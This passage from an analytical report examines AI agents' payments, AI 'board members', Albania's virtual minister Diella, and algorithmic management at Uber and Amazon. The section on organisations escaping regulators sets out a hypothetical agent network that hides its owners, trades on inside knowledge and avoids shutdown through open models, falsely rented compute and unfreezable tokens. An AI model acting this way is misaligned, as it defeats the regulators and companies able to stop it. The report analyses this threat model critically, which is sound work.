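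The supply side looks just as thin. Coinbase's catalogue advertised 25,163 services on Base, but they led to only 811 distinct recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10 or more. Jin and colleagues studied 30 days of payments up to early August 2026 and found 84,314 sellers but only 16,892 buyers, which they interpret as a market in which software repeatedly buys small services. But five sellers for every buyer would be unusual in most markets, and the ratio fits at least as well with operators running many wallets on both sides.

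Even a genuine sale may not involve AI, because an ordinary script can make an x402 payment and leave an identical record. The best current estimate of how much agents spend is in *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), from the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs. Hodge started with $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on three blockchains since May 2025. He removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. He then used two tests to identify likely agents. The loose test accepted any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size, on the theory that an agent shops around while a script keeps paying the same price. The strict test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer to have either registered publicly as an agent or bought from more than one seller.

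Payments that passed the tests made up between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining money, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months. Hodge concedes that the tests may miss agents that use a single service at a fixed price, but they would have to miss an enormous amount for Gartner's forecast to be right. Even if agents had made all 198.9 million payments, they would account for roughly one in ten thousand of the world's non-cash payments.

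Other published totals vary widely. Visa, working with the data firm Artemis, counted $15.0 million up to April 2026 after removing wash trades and tests, while OpenZeppelin (2026) cites the trading firm Keyrock's figure of $73 million for about the same period. None of these counts includes purchases agents make with people's cards, which leave no public record and could well add up to more. In those purchases, however, the agent spends a customer's money in the customer's name.

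### Whether such organisations could escape regulators

Software agents that hold small sums today could hold larger ones later. In June 2025 Gayan Benedict, a former chief information officer of the Reserve Bank of Australia, published *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* in the online magazine *AI Frontiers*. Benedict (2025) forecasts organisations that AI runs largely or entirely by itself, and argues that they would undermine three assumptions behind regulation: that regulators can identify whoever makes the decisions, that they can compel that party to obey the law, and that enforcement happens within a particular jurisdiction. In his example, set in the "near future", a blockchain hides the human owners of a network of AI agents that starts trading shares one morning. By noon the network has significant stakes in a dozen companies and is illegally using inside knowledge to trade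 ahead of others.

Benedict admitted that agents were not yet good enough. In a simulated software company at Carnegie Mellon University, the best model had completed only 24% of its tasks. Models have since improved so much that this is no longer a strong objection. A better one is that an agent usually gets its computer, model and means of payment from companies that can cut it off. The hosting company can close the account, and the model's developer can block access. Circle can freeze USDC at a given address, so a regulator who cannot find an agent's owner can still send an order to Circle. By Hodge's count, 99.6% of the money in x402 payments was in USDC. TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) adds that Coinbase controls Base, so every x402 payment there depends on two trusted companies.

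A determined owner could avoid most of these companies. Truth Terminal already ran on a model that anyone can download, and its developer cannot recall the copies. The owner could rent computers in several countries under false names and keep the agent's funds in ether, which no issuer can freeze. But each step would make the agent less useful. Nearly all the sellers in the x402 catalogue, for example, want USDC. Benedict's share trader would be especially exposed because it would need a broker, and brokers must identify their clients. An organisation that dealt only in tokens would be much harder to stop.

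It is also unclear why many people would want to build an agent they could not control. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, expect most agents to act as proxies for people. They argue that agents with their own resources and a drive to survive are "unlikely to predominate" because they are risky and have little economic use. An investor who wants the profits will keep a copy of the key. This is a good argument about what will be common, but a regulator also has to worry about rare cases. The agent in Benedict's example has owners who are hidden from the authorities but may still be able to overrule it, much as criminals can control a shell company.

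Benedict already seems to be right about identification. Hodge notes that claims to own an agent are voluntary and unverified, that no person reviews each payment, and that the amounts are too small to trigger most controls based on value. By Jin and colleagues' count, public registries held 386,665 agent identities in August 2026, but an entry does not prove who is behind an agent. Benedict proposes public audit records and a "kill switch" that regulators could use if an organisation's trades threatened the financial system. Someone who set up an organisation to evade the law would be unlikely to install one, so in practice the switch would have to be controlled by hosting companies, token issuers and brokers, many of which can already cut off a customer.

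### The case for control by platforms

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect nearly the opposite of what Benedict does. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, they argue that agents will by default belong to the companies that dominate search, shopping and communication, or to AI companies trying to replace them. The incumbents already have the users and data on how those users work. They have invested billions in AI models and want a return, and they can buy or undercut smaller rivals. A user whose agent has learned her habits over several years will find it hard to switch to another.

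Suppose she asks it for a good kettle. It could favour one made by the platform, or by a seller who pays the platform to promote it. She keeps formal authority because she can cancel the order, but she sees only one kettle and never learns which others the agent passed over. The platform would have much of the effective authority over what she buys. Kapoor and colleagues instead propose "agent advocates", which would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud and act only for that user. These would need affordable computing, capable models that platforms do not own, open technical standards, and rules to stop platforms from shutting them out.

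Developments since then mostly favour their forecast over Benedict's. Coinbase introduced x402, Google has its own standard for authorising purchases, and OpenAI and Stripe have one for purchases inside a chat. The foundation that now oversees x402 launched in July 2026 with 40 members, including Google, Visa, Mastercard and Stripe. An open protocol still leaves room for advocates, because anyone can become a facilitator. Ling and colleagues identified 30 facilitators on Base, but one dominates.

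## AI systems appointed to company boards and to Albania's cabinet

A seat on a company board would give a software agent authority over other people, which a wallet to spend from does not. Directors vote on budgets and mergers, appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and owe legal duties to the company. In 2015 the World Economic Forum asked people in the technology industry when an AI system would first join a board. Several organisations have since announced such appointments, and in September 2025 Albania's prime minister presented an AI system as a member of his cabinet.

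### What the Forum asked

The World Economic Forum launched its survey in March 2015 and received 816 responses from executives and experts in information and communications technology. Respondents estimated when each of 21 "tipping points" would occur, with options from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or "never". One tipping point was "The first Artificial Intelligence (AI) machine on a corporate board of directors".

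Of the respondents, 45.2% expected this to happen within ten years, the lowest share for any of the 21 items. Another 30.5% said it would never happen, the highest share of "never" for any item. The remaining quarter or so expected it after 2025. The Forum gave 2026 as the average expected date, but calculated it only from respondents who thought the event would happen. Its appendix mentions the alternative of counting "never" as an arbitrary figure such as 50 years. Using 50 years would have moved the average to about 2038, since 0.695 × 11 + 0.305 × 50 is roughly 23 years.

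The item did not specify whether the machine needed a vote, whether the law had to recognise it as a director, or whether a tiny firm would count. The respondents also came from an industry where people know much more about software than about company law, which in many countries allows only humans to be directors.

### VITAL, Tang Yu, Aiden Insight and SKAI

The first such appointment was announced before the survey began. In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong firm that invests in treatments for diseases of old age, said that a program called VITAL had joined its board and would vote on investments. VITAL estimated which young biotechnology companies would succeed by analysing data such as their funding, patents and clinical trials. Hong Kong law does not recognise a program as a director. In 2017 Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, told the business newspaper *Nikkei*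 that the firm treated VITAL as a board member with observer status. But he said that the directors had agreed to make no investment without VITAL's support, and that the firm would have gone out of business without it.

If Kaminskiy's account is right, VITAL had no formal authority but a great deal of effective authority, because the human directors had agreed to let it block any investment. This veto gave it much more power than a vote would have. On a board of six people and one program, the program's vote changes the result only when the people split three to three. Even if all six voted by coin toss, that would happen only 31% of the time, and it would be rarer on real boards, whose members mostly agree. But the directors could have ended the agreement at any time, and the only evidence for it comes from Kaminskiy, who had an interest in promoting the firm.

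In August 2022 NetDragon, a Chinese company that makes online games and educational software, appointed a "virtual humanoid robot" called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive, not as a director, of its main subsidiary, Fujian NetDragon Websoft. NetDragon kept a human chief executive and board for the parent company. It announced that Tang Yu would speed up routine work, supply data for decisions and help to manage risk. Some of those tasks could involve real authority over staff, but the announcement did not identify any decision that Tang Yu could make against a human manager's wishes. The Finnish company Tieto had made a similar appointment in 2016, when it put a program called Alicia T. on the management team of one business unit and said the program could vote there.

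In February 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate then worth over $200 billion, appointed a system called Aiden Insight to its board as a non-voting observer. Aiden Insight was supposed to analyse data during meetings, assess risks and track the company's performance on ethics and compliance. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, built it with Microsoft's technology. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chaired both G42 and International Holding Company, so the system was hardly an independent check on him. Whoever trains an adviser shapes its advice, so Park's point about vendors applies here too.

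The strongest claim came from Samruk-Kazyna, the Kazakh state fund that owns much of the country's oil, rail and power industry. In October 2025 it announced that a system called SKAI had become an independent, voting member of its board. The fund said it had trained SKAI on its internal documents and board decisions going back to 2008. But Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors. Unless the fund has a special exemption, SKAI's vote has no legal force, and the other directors would be following it by choice. Minutes recording a close vote, with SKAI on the winning side and the fund bound by the result, would be good evidence of real authority, but the fund does not appear to have published any.

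### Scoring the survey

The survey's 45% can be treated as a rough probability that an AI system would be on a board by the end of 2025. Its Brier score is then (0.45 − 1)² = 0.3025 if this happened and (0.45 − 0)² = 0.2025 if it did not. Both scores are close to the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get.

VITAL and Aiden Insight were observers, and Tang Yu held a management job, so none of them satisfies a criterion that requires a director. VITAL's appointment was also already public when the survey was taken in March 2015, so if it counted, there was nothing left to forecast. SKAI is the only remaining candidate. Judged by the announcement, the event happened about three months before the end of 2025, but under the law it probably did not happen. A strict reader could also object that respondents chose "10 years" in March 2015 and that SKAI came seven months after that period ended, although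 the Forum itself restated the answers as forecasts for 2025.

The legal reading is better because a director's vote matters only if it binds the company. On that reading, the score is 0.2025, and the 30.5% who said "never" could still be right.

The 45% is also hard to score as a forecast, because it is a share of respondents rather than a probability. The World Economic Forum's (2015) press release described the results as a snapshot of "how likely" each technology was to reach its tipping point in a given year, but the share doesn't measure that. Suppose respondents answered "10 years" or less whenever they thought the event more likely than not to happen within 10 years. The share would then have been zero if everyone had put the chance at 40%, and 100% if everyone had put it at 60%. A share of 45% fits any average probability from about 22.5%, if the optimists put the chance just above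 50% and the others put it at zero, to 72.5%, if the optimists were certain and the others put it just under 50%. If the event did not happen, those averages would have Brier scores of 0.05 and 0.53. The survey therefore shows that the technology industry was divided, but not how well calibrated anyone was.

### Albania's virtual minister

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. That September, after winning a fourth term, Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced it as a member of his new cabinet. It would handle public procurement, in which the state invites companies to bid for contracts and chooses among them. According to the Irish news site The Journal, Diella would take "all decisions on public tenders", and Rama said this would make the tenders "100% corruption-free".

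The newspaper Tirana Times reported that President Bajram Begaj's decree appointing Rama as prime minister also gave him direct responsibility for Diella, under Article 3. Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025) describes the decree as authorising Rama to create a virtual ministry. On either account, the formal authority went to Rama rather than Diella. He could let software make certain decisions, but he could revoke that delegation and would answer for it politically.

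Opponents objected that a program cannot be a minister. Albania's constitution opens the post to anyone eligible for parliament, which means an adult citizen. The government replied, in an address to parliament delivered by the avatar, that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, Associated Press, 2025). This is true but does not address the citizenship requirement. The government's better defence is Article 3, since a program for which the prime minister is responsible need not hold any office. But on that defence, "minister" is only a title. Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks when Rama presented the cabinet, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. A year later, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported a challenge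 before the Constitutional Court.

The same article noted that no named person was legally responsible for Diella's decisions. This is compatible with the decree, because political responsibility for a system is different from liability for a particular decision. If the system wrongly excluded a construction company from a €5 million tender, the company would want to know which official had made the decision, why, and whom to sue, but Article 3 of the decree names only the prime minister.

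The actor Anila Bisha sued for €1 million and asked for Diella to be suspended immediately. She had agreed to let the state use her face and voice for the assistant on e-Albania, but says she never agreed to play a minister. *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Τα Νέα, reports that an administrative court in Tirana refused the suspension but allowed the case to continue. The government denies misusing her likeness. A court could evidently have taken the minister offline over a dispute about an actor's contract.

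### What Diella had decided by late 2026

Nobody has publicly identified a tender that Diella awarded. The German broadcaster DW called it technically still a chatbot working within set limits. DW also quoted the computing expert Besmir Semanaj, who knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In September 2026 Albania's procurement chief said the project was still in development, according to an article by the Spanish news agency EFE, republished by ABC Color.

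The most detailed account comes from Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a policy paper for the European Movement in Albania. From public information and her own enquiries, she understood that the state's information technology agency, AKSHI, would buy a different AI system for procurement. She considered Rama's announcement political communication bordering on public relations. She also examined the procurement law, which parliament had amended in 2024, before Diella existed. The amendments allow AI to do four things:

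- help to draft the documents that invite bids;
- support electronic auctions and purchasing systems that stay open to new suppliers;
- freeze or unfreeze a tender automatically, depending on the response to a complaint;
- monitor whether suppliers carry out their contracts.

The list does not include choosing the winner. The third item comes closest to a binding decision, because freezing a tender stops every bidder. Control over that step could also be valuable. Prosecutors suspect that criminals kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him so that he would withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Brojka found that the amendments do not settle which institution would be liable if a system went wrong, or how anyone would monitor it.

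On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new model of centralised procurement with its own administration, the state broadcaster reported (Kokonozi 2026, *Rama*). Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reported that AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella would keep a virtual file on each business so that companies no longer had to collect paperwork for every bid. In a video message for the occasion, the avatar said it would contribute to procurement and cited more than three million interactions with the public and over 160,000 documents issued (24 Orë, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). These services are useful, but issuing a certificate to someone entitled to it involves very little discretion.

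Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, that would concentrate on procurement. He promised that people could check the whole process by hand, and Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him admitting that this was "contrary to what was said at the beginning". The process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", and losing bidders would be able to examine every page. This is a retreat from the original promise but also an improvement, because being able to inspect the process is more useful to a losing bidder than an assurance that the system is trustworthy.

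In spring 2025, before he made Diella a minister, Rama said that AI would power 95% of procurement and that he expected the system to be fully operational by the end of 2026, according to Tirfax News. In November 2026 he announced that work on the new system was about to begin, with money for it in the 2027 budget. The end of 2026 is only a few weeks away, so his forecast will almost certainly prove wrong.

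### Whether software can resist corruption

Rama's argument for Diella starts from Albania's real problem with corruption. Brojka cites a count of 30 former senior officials prosecuted and 10 convicted in corruption cases, and Transparency International ranks Albania 91st of 182 countries in its index of perceived corruption. The European Union, which Albania hopes to join by 2030, wants to see improvement. In January 2026 Rama told the *New York Times* that technology has no friends, does not accept a coffee and is not afraid of reprisals. He called Albania "a country of cousins", where it is hard to keep dealings completely fair. Unlike a program, an official who evaluates bids may be related to a bidder or afraid of one.

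Some of the people Brojka consulted see merit in a narrower version of this. Software could record who opened which document and give outsiders fewer chances to influence an evaluation. It could also replace vague criteria, such as whether a bidder's experience is "sufficient", with numerical ones that make it harder for an official to favour a friend.

Critics mainly reply that a corrupt official can get around a program that can't be bribed by influencing the people who write the tender, choose the training data or maintain the software. Suppose a town wants to buy buses, and an official adds a requirement for a door mechanism that only his cousin's company sells. A program that applied the criteria exactly would award the contract to the cousin's company. Brojka argues that if past tenders went to certain companies because of hidden corruption, a system trained on those tenders would favour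 the same companies, and its apparent neutrality would make the results look legitimate.

This worry stopped being only theoretical on 16 December 2025, when Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced that they had uncovered manipulation of tenders at AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella. Two senior officials were placed under house arrest, and prosecutors declared two other men wanted, Tirana Times reported. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that prosecutors accuse the officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. It also reports that the agency's director and deputy director face charges, along with the owners of two technology companies, and that the authorities have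 ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. As of August 2026 nobody had been indicted, and the contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

The organisation with the access needed to tamper with Diella may have been corrupt at the top, but the case does not show that anyone tampered with it. A scholar named Hoxhaj partly defended the government in a *New York Times* article that Alfapress reprinted. He understood the scepticism but pointed out that the government had not interfered with the investigation, and that the accused had been exposed rather than protected. This is a fair point, but it supports Albania's prosecutors more than it supports Diella, since people uncovered the alleged scheme by ordinary detective work.

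Rama's emphasis has also changed. When he defended Diella before the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, he said that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). A chatbot can plausibly achieve the first of these aims.

### AI systems in other governments

No other government appears to have made an AI system a minister since Albania did. The United Arab Emirates has come closest. In June 2025, three months before Diella's promotion, its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become a non-voting, advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of all federal bodies and state-owned companies. The Emirati plan attracted less attention than Albania's but may matter more, because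 one system advising the cabinet and dozens of boards could influence many decisions in the same direction. If it contained a mistaken assumption about future oil prices, for example, every board might receive the same bad advice, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

Other governments have given AI systems lesser titles. In March 2023, Romania's prime minister introduced a program called Ion as an honorary adviser to collect citizens' opinions from the internet. In May 2024, Ukraine's foreign ministry presented Victoria Shi, an avatar that reads out consular statements, and said that human staff write them.

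Albania also plans to give AI assistants to members of its parliament. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's commentary, *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*, describes 83 assistants, one for each of 83 members, that the government expected to have working by the end of 2026. Rama's Socialists hold 83 of the 140 seats. The assistants would record sessions, brief members on debates they had missed and suggest responses. They would have no formal power, but a member who skips a debate and votes based on an assistant's summary gives some effective authority to the assistant, and so to whoever configured it.

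### Forecasts about boards after 2025

In October 2024 Gartner predicted that by 2029, 10% of the world's boards would use AI guidance to challenge executive decisions material to their business. This is far more cautious than the Forum's item, since the AI system needs neither a seat nor a vote. It is also much harder to check, because boards meet in private and Gartner did not specify how often they must use the guidance or how a challenge would be recognised. A director who asks a chatbot to find weak assumptions in the papers for a proposed takeover is arguably already doing what Gartner described. If one such director per board is enough, the 10% may have been reached well before 2029.

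Advice of this kind could change who controls a company even if no AI system is appointed to its board. Directors usually know less than the executives they supervise. Suppose executives are informed about nine proposals in ten, and AI raises the share directors are informed about from one in ten to half. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the executives would then effectively decide 45% of cases instead of 81%. The board would gain the control that executives lost if directors used the advice to form their own view, but the program and its vendor would gain it if directors simply repeated the advice.

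Cautious forecasts have so far been more accurate than bold ones. In 2017, *Nikkei* reported that Kaminskiy expected AI to be running Asian companies within five years. Tang Yu's appointment came a few months after that deadline, and it fulfils the forecast only if the job title is accepted as proof. Torre, Teigland and Engstam (2019), in *AI leadership and the future of corporate governance*, expected that digital technology would not make directors obsolete in the foreseeable future, because the growing complexity of their work would make competent people more necessary. Directors have not become obsolete so far, but this reason has become weaker, because AI systems can now read thousands of pages of company documents and find problems in them, which is much of what makes a director's work complex. The firmer obstacle is that somebody has to owe a director's duties and pay the damages,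 and most company law still requires that to be a human being or, in some places, another company.

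## Platforms and software that manage workers

In ride-hailing and food delivery, software assigns jobs to millions of people, shows them what each job pays, and can bar them from working. No program there is called a manager, whereas the AI systems that joined boards and a cabinet received titles without much proven authority. Gartner forecast software management of this kind in October 2015, in the same press release as its prediction that autonomous agents would take part in 5% of transactions. It expected more than 3 million workers worldwide to have a "robo-boss" by 2018.

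### Gartner's robo-boss

Gartner expected supervision to become a matter of measuring what workers produced and how customers rated them, and thought that "smart machine managers" would use such measurements faster and more effectively than people. The machines would make decisions that previously only human managers could make. The forecast was about supervising workers, not controlling the company. Four months earlier, Gartner (2015) had said of smart machines in general that "humans can choose to remain in control".

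Uber alone passed the 3 million mark. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Uber (2019) reported 3.9 million drivers, including couriers, in the last quarter of 2018. They completed 1.5 billion trips, an average of just under 30 per driver per week, so the figure does not consist only of dormant accounts. It excludes China, Russia and South-East Asia, where Uber had handed its business to local rivals in return for minority stakes. Fortune (2019) reports another 1.9 million drivers for Lyft, Uber's American competitor, though people who drove for both are counted twice.

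By Gartner's own description, its prediction came true. The apps measured output and customer ratings and acted on them. Uber handled about 190 trips a second, far too many for human dispatchers to assign one by one. The software was supervising workers because it did what a manager does, and nobody had to appoint it as manager.

The legal status of Uber's drivers does not settle the forecast, because a self-employed driver can still be closely supervised. Uber would object that its drivers run their own businesses, choose their own hours and have no supervisor. Courts have disagreed about drivers' status. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the drivers who had sued were workers. According to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, a Dutch court found that drivers were employees, partly because of the disciplining effect of the rating system, but in January 2026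 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to give all of Uber's drivers that status.

A better objection is that the forecast was easy. Uber's app was already assigning and pricing rides in October 2015, so the forecast required only that such platforms grow. It is also unclear how far Uber's software in 2018 learned from past staffing decisions, as Gartner's machine managers were supposed to. Gartner did not specify how to judge the forecast, so it counts as fulfilled only by a test chosen afterwards. It still did much better than the 5% forecast beside it, probably because a robo-boss does not need to own anything or operate outside human control.

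### How an app gives orders

The fullest description of how this works in practice comes from Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, who studied Uber together with British drivers and a non-profit that represents them. For a driver in London, the app exercises authority in four steps:

1. It chooses a driver for each passenger and offers him the job. He can decline, but some drivers suspect that declining brings fewer offers later. They cannot check this, so they accept trips they do not want, just in case.
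2. It sets his pay. Uber used to charge by time and distance and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. Since 2023 its software has calculated the passenger's price and the driver's fee separately, from the place, the hour, the likelihood of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose. The driver does not see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids him to ask.
3. It keeps score. Passengers rate the driver, and other software estimates how likely he is to be committing fraud.
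4. It blocks his account if the rating falls too low or the fraud estimate looks bad, and he stops earning at once.

People can intervene at the fourth step, by checking a case before the platform blocks someone or by hearing that person's complaint afterwards, but they do not always do so. In its notice *Automated decisions*, the French data protection authority, CNIL, reports that its Dutch counterpart found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and when it permanently removed some for low ratings.

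At the first two steps, nobody at the company reviews individual cases. Its staff can change the pricing formula or the rating threshold, but any change applies to every driver at once. There is no longer a supervisor between the staff and the drivers who could notice that a good driver had a bad week because his father was ill.

### What a new pricing formula did to drivers

Binns and colleagues studied drivers' earnings before and after Uber switched to separate prices in 2023. They used records that 258 drivers had obtained from Uber under data protection law and donated, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Of the 114 drivers with data for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for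 a job than carrying passengers. Uber does not pay for this waiting time, since pay starts only when a driver sets off for a pickup.

Uber had said that its share of fares remained stable. Its average share per trip did stay at 25%, but it took a larger share of expensive trips, so it kept more than 25% of total fares. For example, if Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34%. Binns and colleagues estimate that what Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 in the period up to February 2022 to £11.70 after the change.

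The change also made drivers' experience much less useful for predicting their pay. Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on each year's trips and used it to predict pay the following year. This worked well in most years, but the model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay less accurately than guessing the average every time. The model trained on 2023 trips explained 89% of the variation in 2024 pay, so the new formula did follow a pattern, but drivers had to learn it from scratch.

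The study cannot prove that the formula caused the fall in pay. The drivers were volunteers who had approached an advocacy group, and the study had no comparison group. Passenger demand was also changing, and drivers complained that many new drivers were competing for the same jobs. The evidence about how Uber divides each fare is stronger, because the formula directly sets that division.

### How far it has spread

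Ordinary employers use such software too, though estimates of how many vary widely. The highest estimates come from a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90% of managers in the United States said their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The figure was 81% in France, 78% in Germany and Spain, 76% in Italy and 40% in Japan.

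These numbers are weak evidence that software has authority over workers, because the definition covers even a program that only records working hours, with or without AI. Tools for punishing poor performance are better evidence, and only 14% of managers across the six countries reported one, compared with 23% for tools that reward good performance. The United States is again an exception, with more than three-quarters of managers saying their firms had at least ten of the fifteen tools on the list.

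Surveying workers gives lower figures than the OECD's survey of firms. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed people in every EU country in 2024 and 2025, with a sample of 70,316 according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. The Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that 24% of workers said software set their schedules and 21% said it assigned their tasks (40% in Poland). Only 2% were under strong forms of both monitoring and algorithmic management. The two surveys are compatible because the OECD's figure includes a firm even if software manages only one team in ten, while nine-tenths of that firm's staff would say that no software manages them. Workers may also not know whether software produced their rota.

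About 200 million people work in the EU, so 21% is roughly 40 million. If any software that assigns tasks counts as a robo-boss, Gartner's figure of 3 million now looks very small. Far fewer workers have one if the software must also evaluate and penalise them.

Using the same survey, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that workers under algorithmic management tended to have less autonomy, less freedom to take breaks and more stress. The link was strongest where software determined how and how fast people did their tasks. This is a correlation, and firms may well choose such software for jobs that were already stressful.

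### Amazon's warehouse managers push back

Amazon has tested such software in warehouses that still have human supervisors. In June 2026 Business Insider reported on internal documents about the system, called Full Facility Load Balancing. It rechecked staffing about every three minutes and flagged workers to move from quiet stations to busy ones, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million working hours and $193 million a year. Amazon called these figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

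A month later Business Insider reported that some warehouse managers were ignoring the recommendations. One asked the engineers to switch the system off immediately and offered to explain afterwards, according to HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*. Managers complained that the system removed people from critical areas, and that it removed them after a brief dip in parcels, just before the work picked up again. One asked whether it understood that a man weighing 113 kilos was much better at chasing parcels than a 67-year-old woman weighing under 45.

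Amazon's documents put much of the blame on the managers. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026) reports that the documents accused some warehouses of keeping more staff than they needed and of editing time records to hide hours. One document concluded that good recommendations were not enough without a system to enforce them, and a plan set "hard enforcement" as the goal for 2026.

Amazon replied that the premise of the story was wrong. It said it was testing the software at a small number of American sites to give managers better information, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. It added that the quotations came from an early planning document and described problems that were neither widespread nor persistent. All this may be true of the test, but it doesn't establish what Amazon intends to do afterwards, which was the subject of the enforcement plan.

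The documents also argued that nobody can properly measure an algorithm's accuracy while managers keep overriding it. This is partly right, because if a manager refuses to move five people, nobody learns what they would have achieved elsewhere. But Amazon could find out by enforcing the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and comparing the results. Permanent enforcement would remove the people best placed to notice when the software was wrong.

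For now, Amazon's managers can evidently overrule the system. If its decisions were strictly enforced, managers might keep their job titles but lose most of their effective authority to whoever at Amazon sets the software's goals.

### Human review in the courts and in EU law

Drivers have fared fairly well in court when challenging the last of the four steps, the blocked account. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers whom Uber had dismissed over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the judges found the reviews "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner 2023) and therefore treated the decisions as fully automated. They also applied the rules on automated decisions to assigning rides, setting prices and rating drivers, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The court required Uber to explain its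 reasons to the drivers. That October a lower court found that Uber had failed to do so for two of them, and the drivers' union ADCU put the resulting penalties at €584,000. The Dutch regulator's fine over automated decisions was nearly €825 million.

An Australian case shows that human involvement can add little to a decision based on a rating. On 10 April 2026, the country's Fair Work Commission ordered Uber Eats to reinstate Umair Ayyub, a delivery driver in Canberra. HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* describes his removal as automated and notes that his customer rating had risen back above the required 85% after a final warning. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Uber's employees were involved but focused on the rating and did not consider his side of the story. The commission called this "illogical and arbitrary".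 In both accounts, the rating determined his removal, as SCHUFA's score determined the outcome for the bank's customers.

To make human review effective, the EU's Platform Work Directive requires that only a human being decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, a law firm's guide, adds that the staff who oversee the software need training and the authority to override it, and that platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job. That last protection matters because a reviewer who keeps reversing the software's decisions costs her employer money, but the platform still decides how many cases she must clear in an hour.

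EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many were late. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress in August as slow and expected the main Czech rules to start on 1 January 2027. Until a country writes the Directive into law, its workers generally cannot enforce it against a private company. The Directive also covers only digital labour platforms. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, define these broadly enough to include some businesses that do not think of themselves as platforms. The Directive would not normally cover a warehouse that uses staffing software, but the Joint Research Centre wants the policy debate to include such workplaces.

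### Whose authority it is

In all of these cases the authority belongs to the company that owns or runs the software. Uber chose the pricing formula, keeps its share of the fares and pays the fines, and can replace the program at any time. Courts have also treated the company, rather than the app, as the manager. The Seoul High Court held in July 2026 that a delivery rider was under the company's direction while logged in, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2026) reports. In January, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that couriers in cities without local managers could not elect their own works councils, the bodies that represent staff in German firms. The court found that managing couriers by app did not substitute for a local management structure, Eurofound explains, so for this purpose they belong to the central operation or the nearest hub city.

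Uber's 2023 pricing change counts against the larger forecast that AI systems will take authority away from the people who run organisations. Drivers had no say in the change, and Uber's management got what it wanted from it. Software made it possible for authority to move from drivers and local supervisors to head office, but the software gained no independence of its own.

But the same arrangement would make a later handover easier. A new chief executive of a traditional firm has to work through layers of managers who can argue, delay or refuse, as Amazon's did. At a platform, whoever controls the settings can give every worker a new instruction overnight. If Uber let an AI agent choose its pricing formula and rating thresholds, drivers would receive their instructions the same way as before, and there would be no supervisors in between to object.

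## A shop and a café run by AI agents

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a start-up that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023, put one AI agent in charge of almost everything in a San Francisco shop with two or three employees, and another in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agents made many kinds of decision about a few people, whereas Uber's software makes a few kinds of decision about millions. The shop and the café were both still losing money months later, and people at Andon Labs had to step in several times.

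### From a simulated vending machine to a real one

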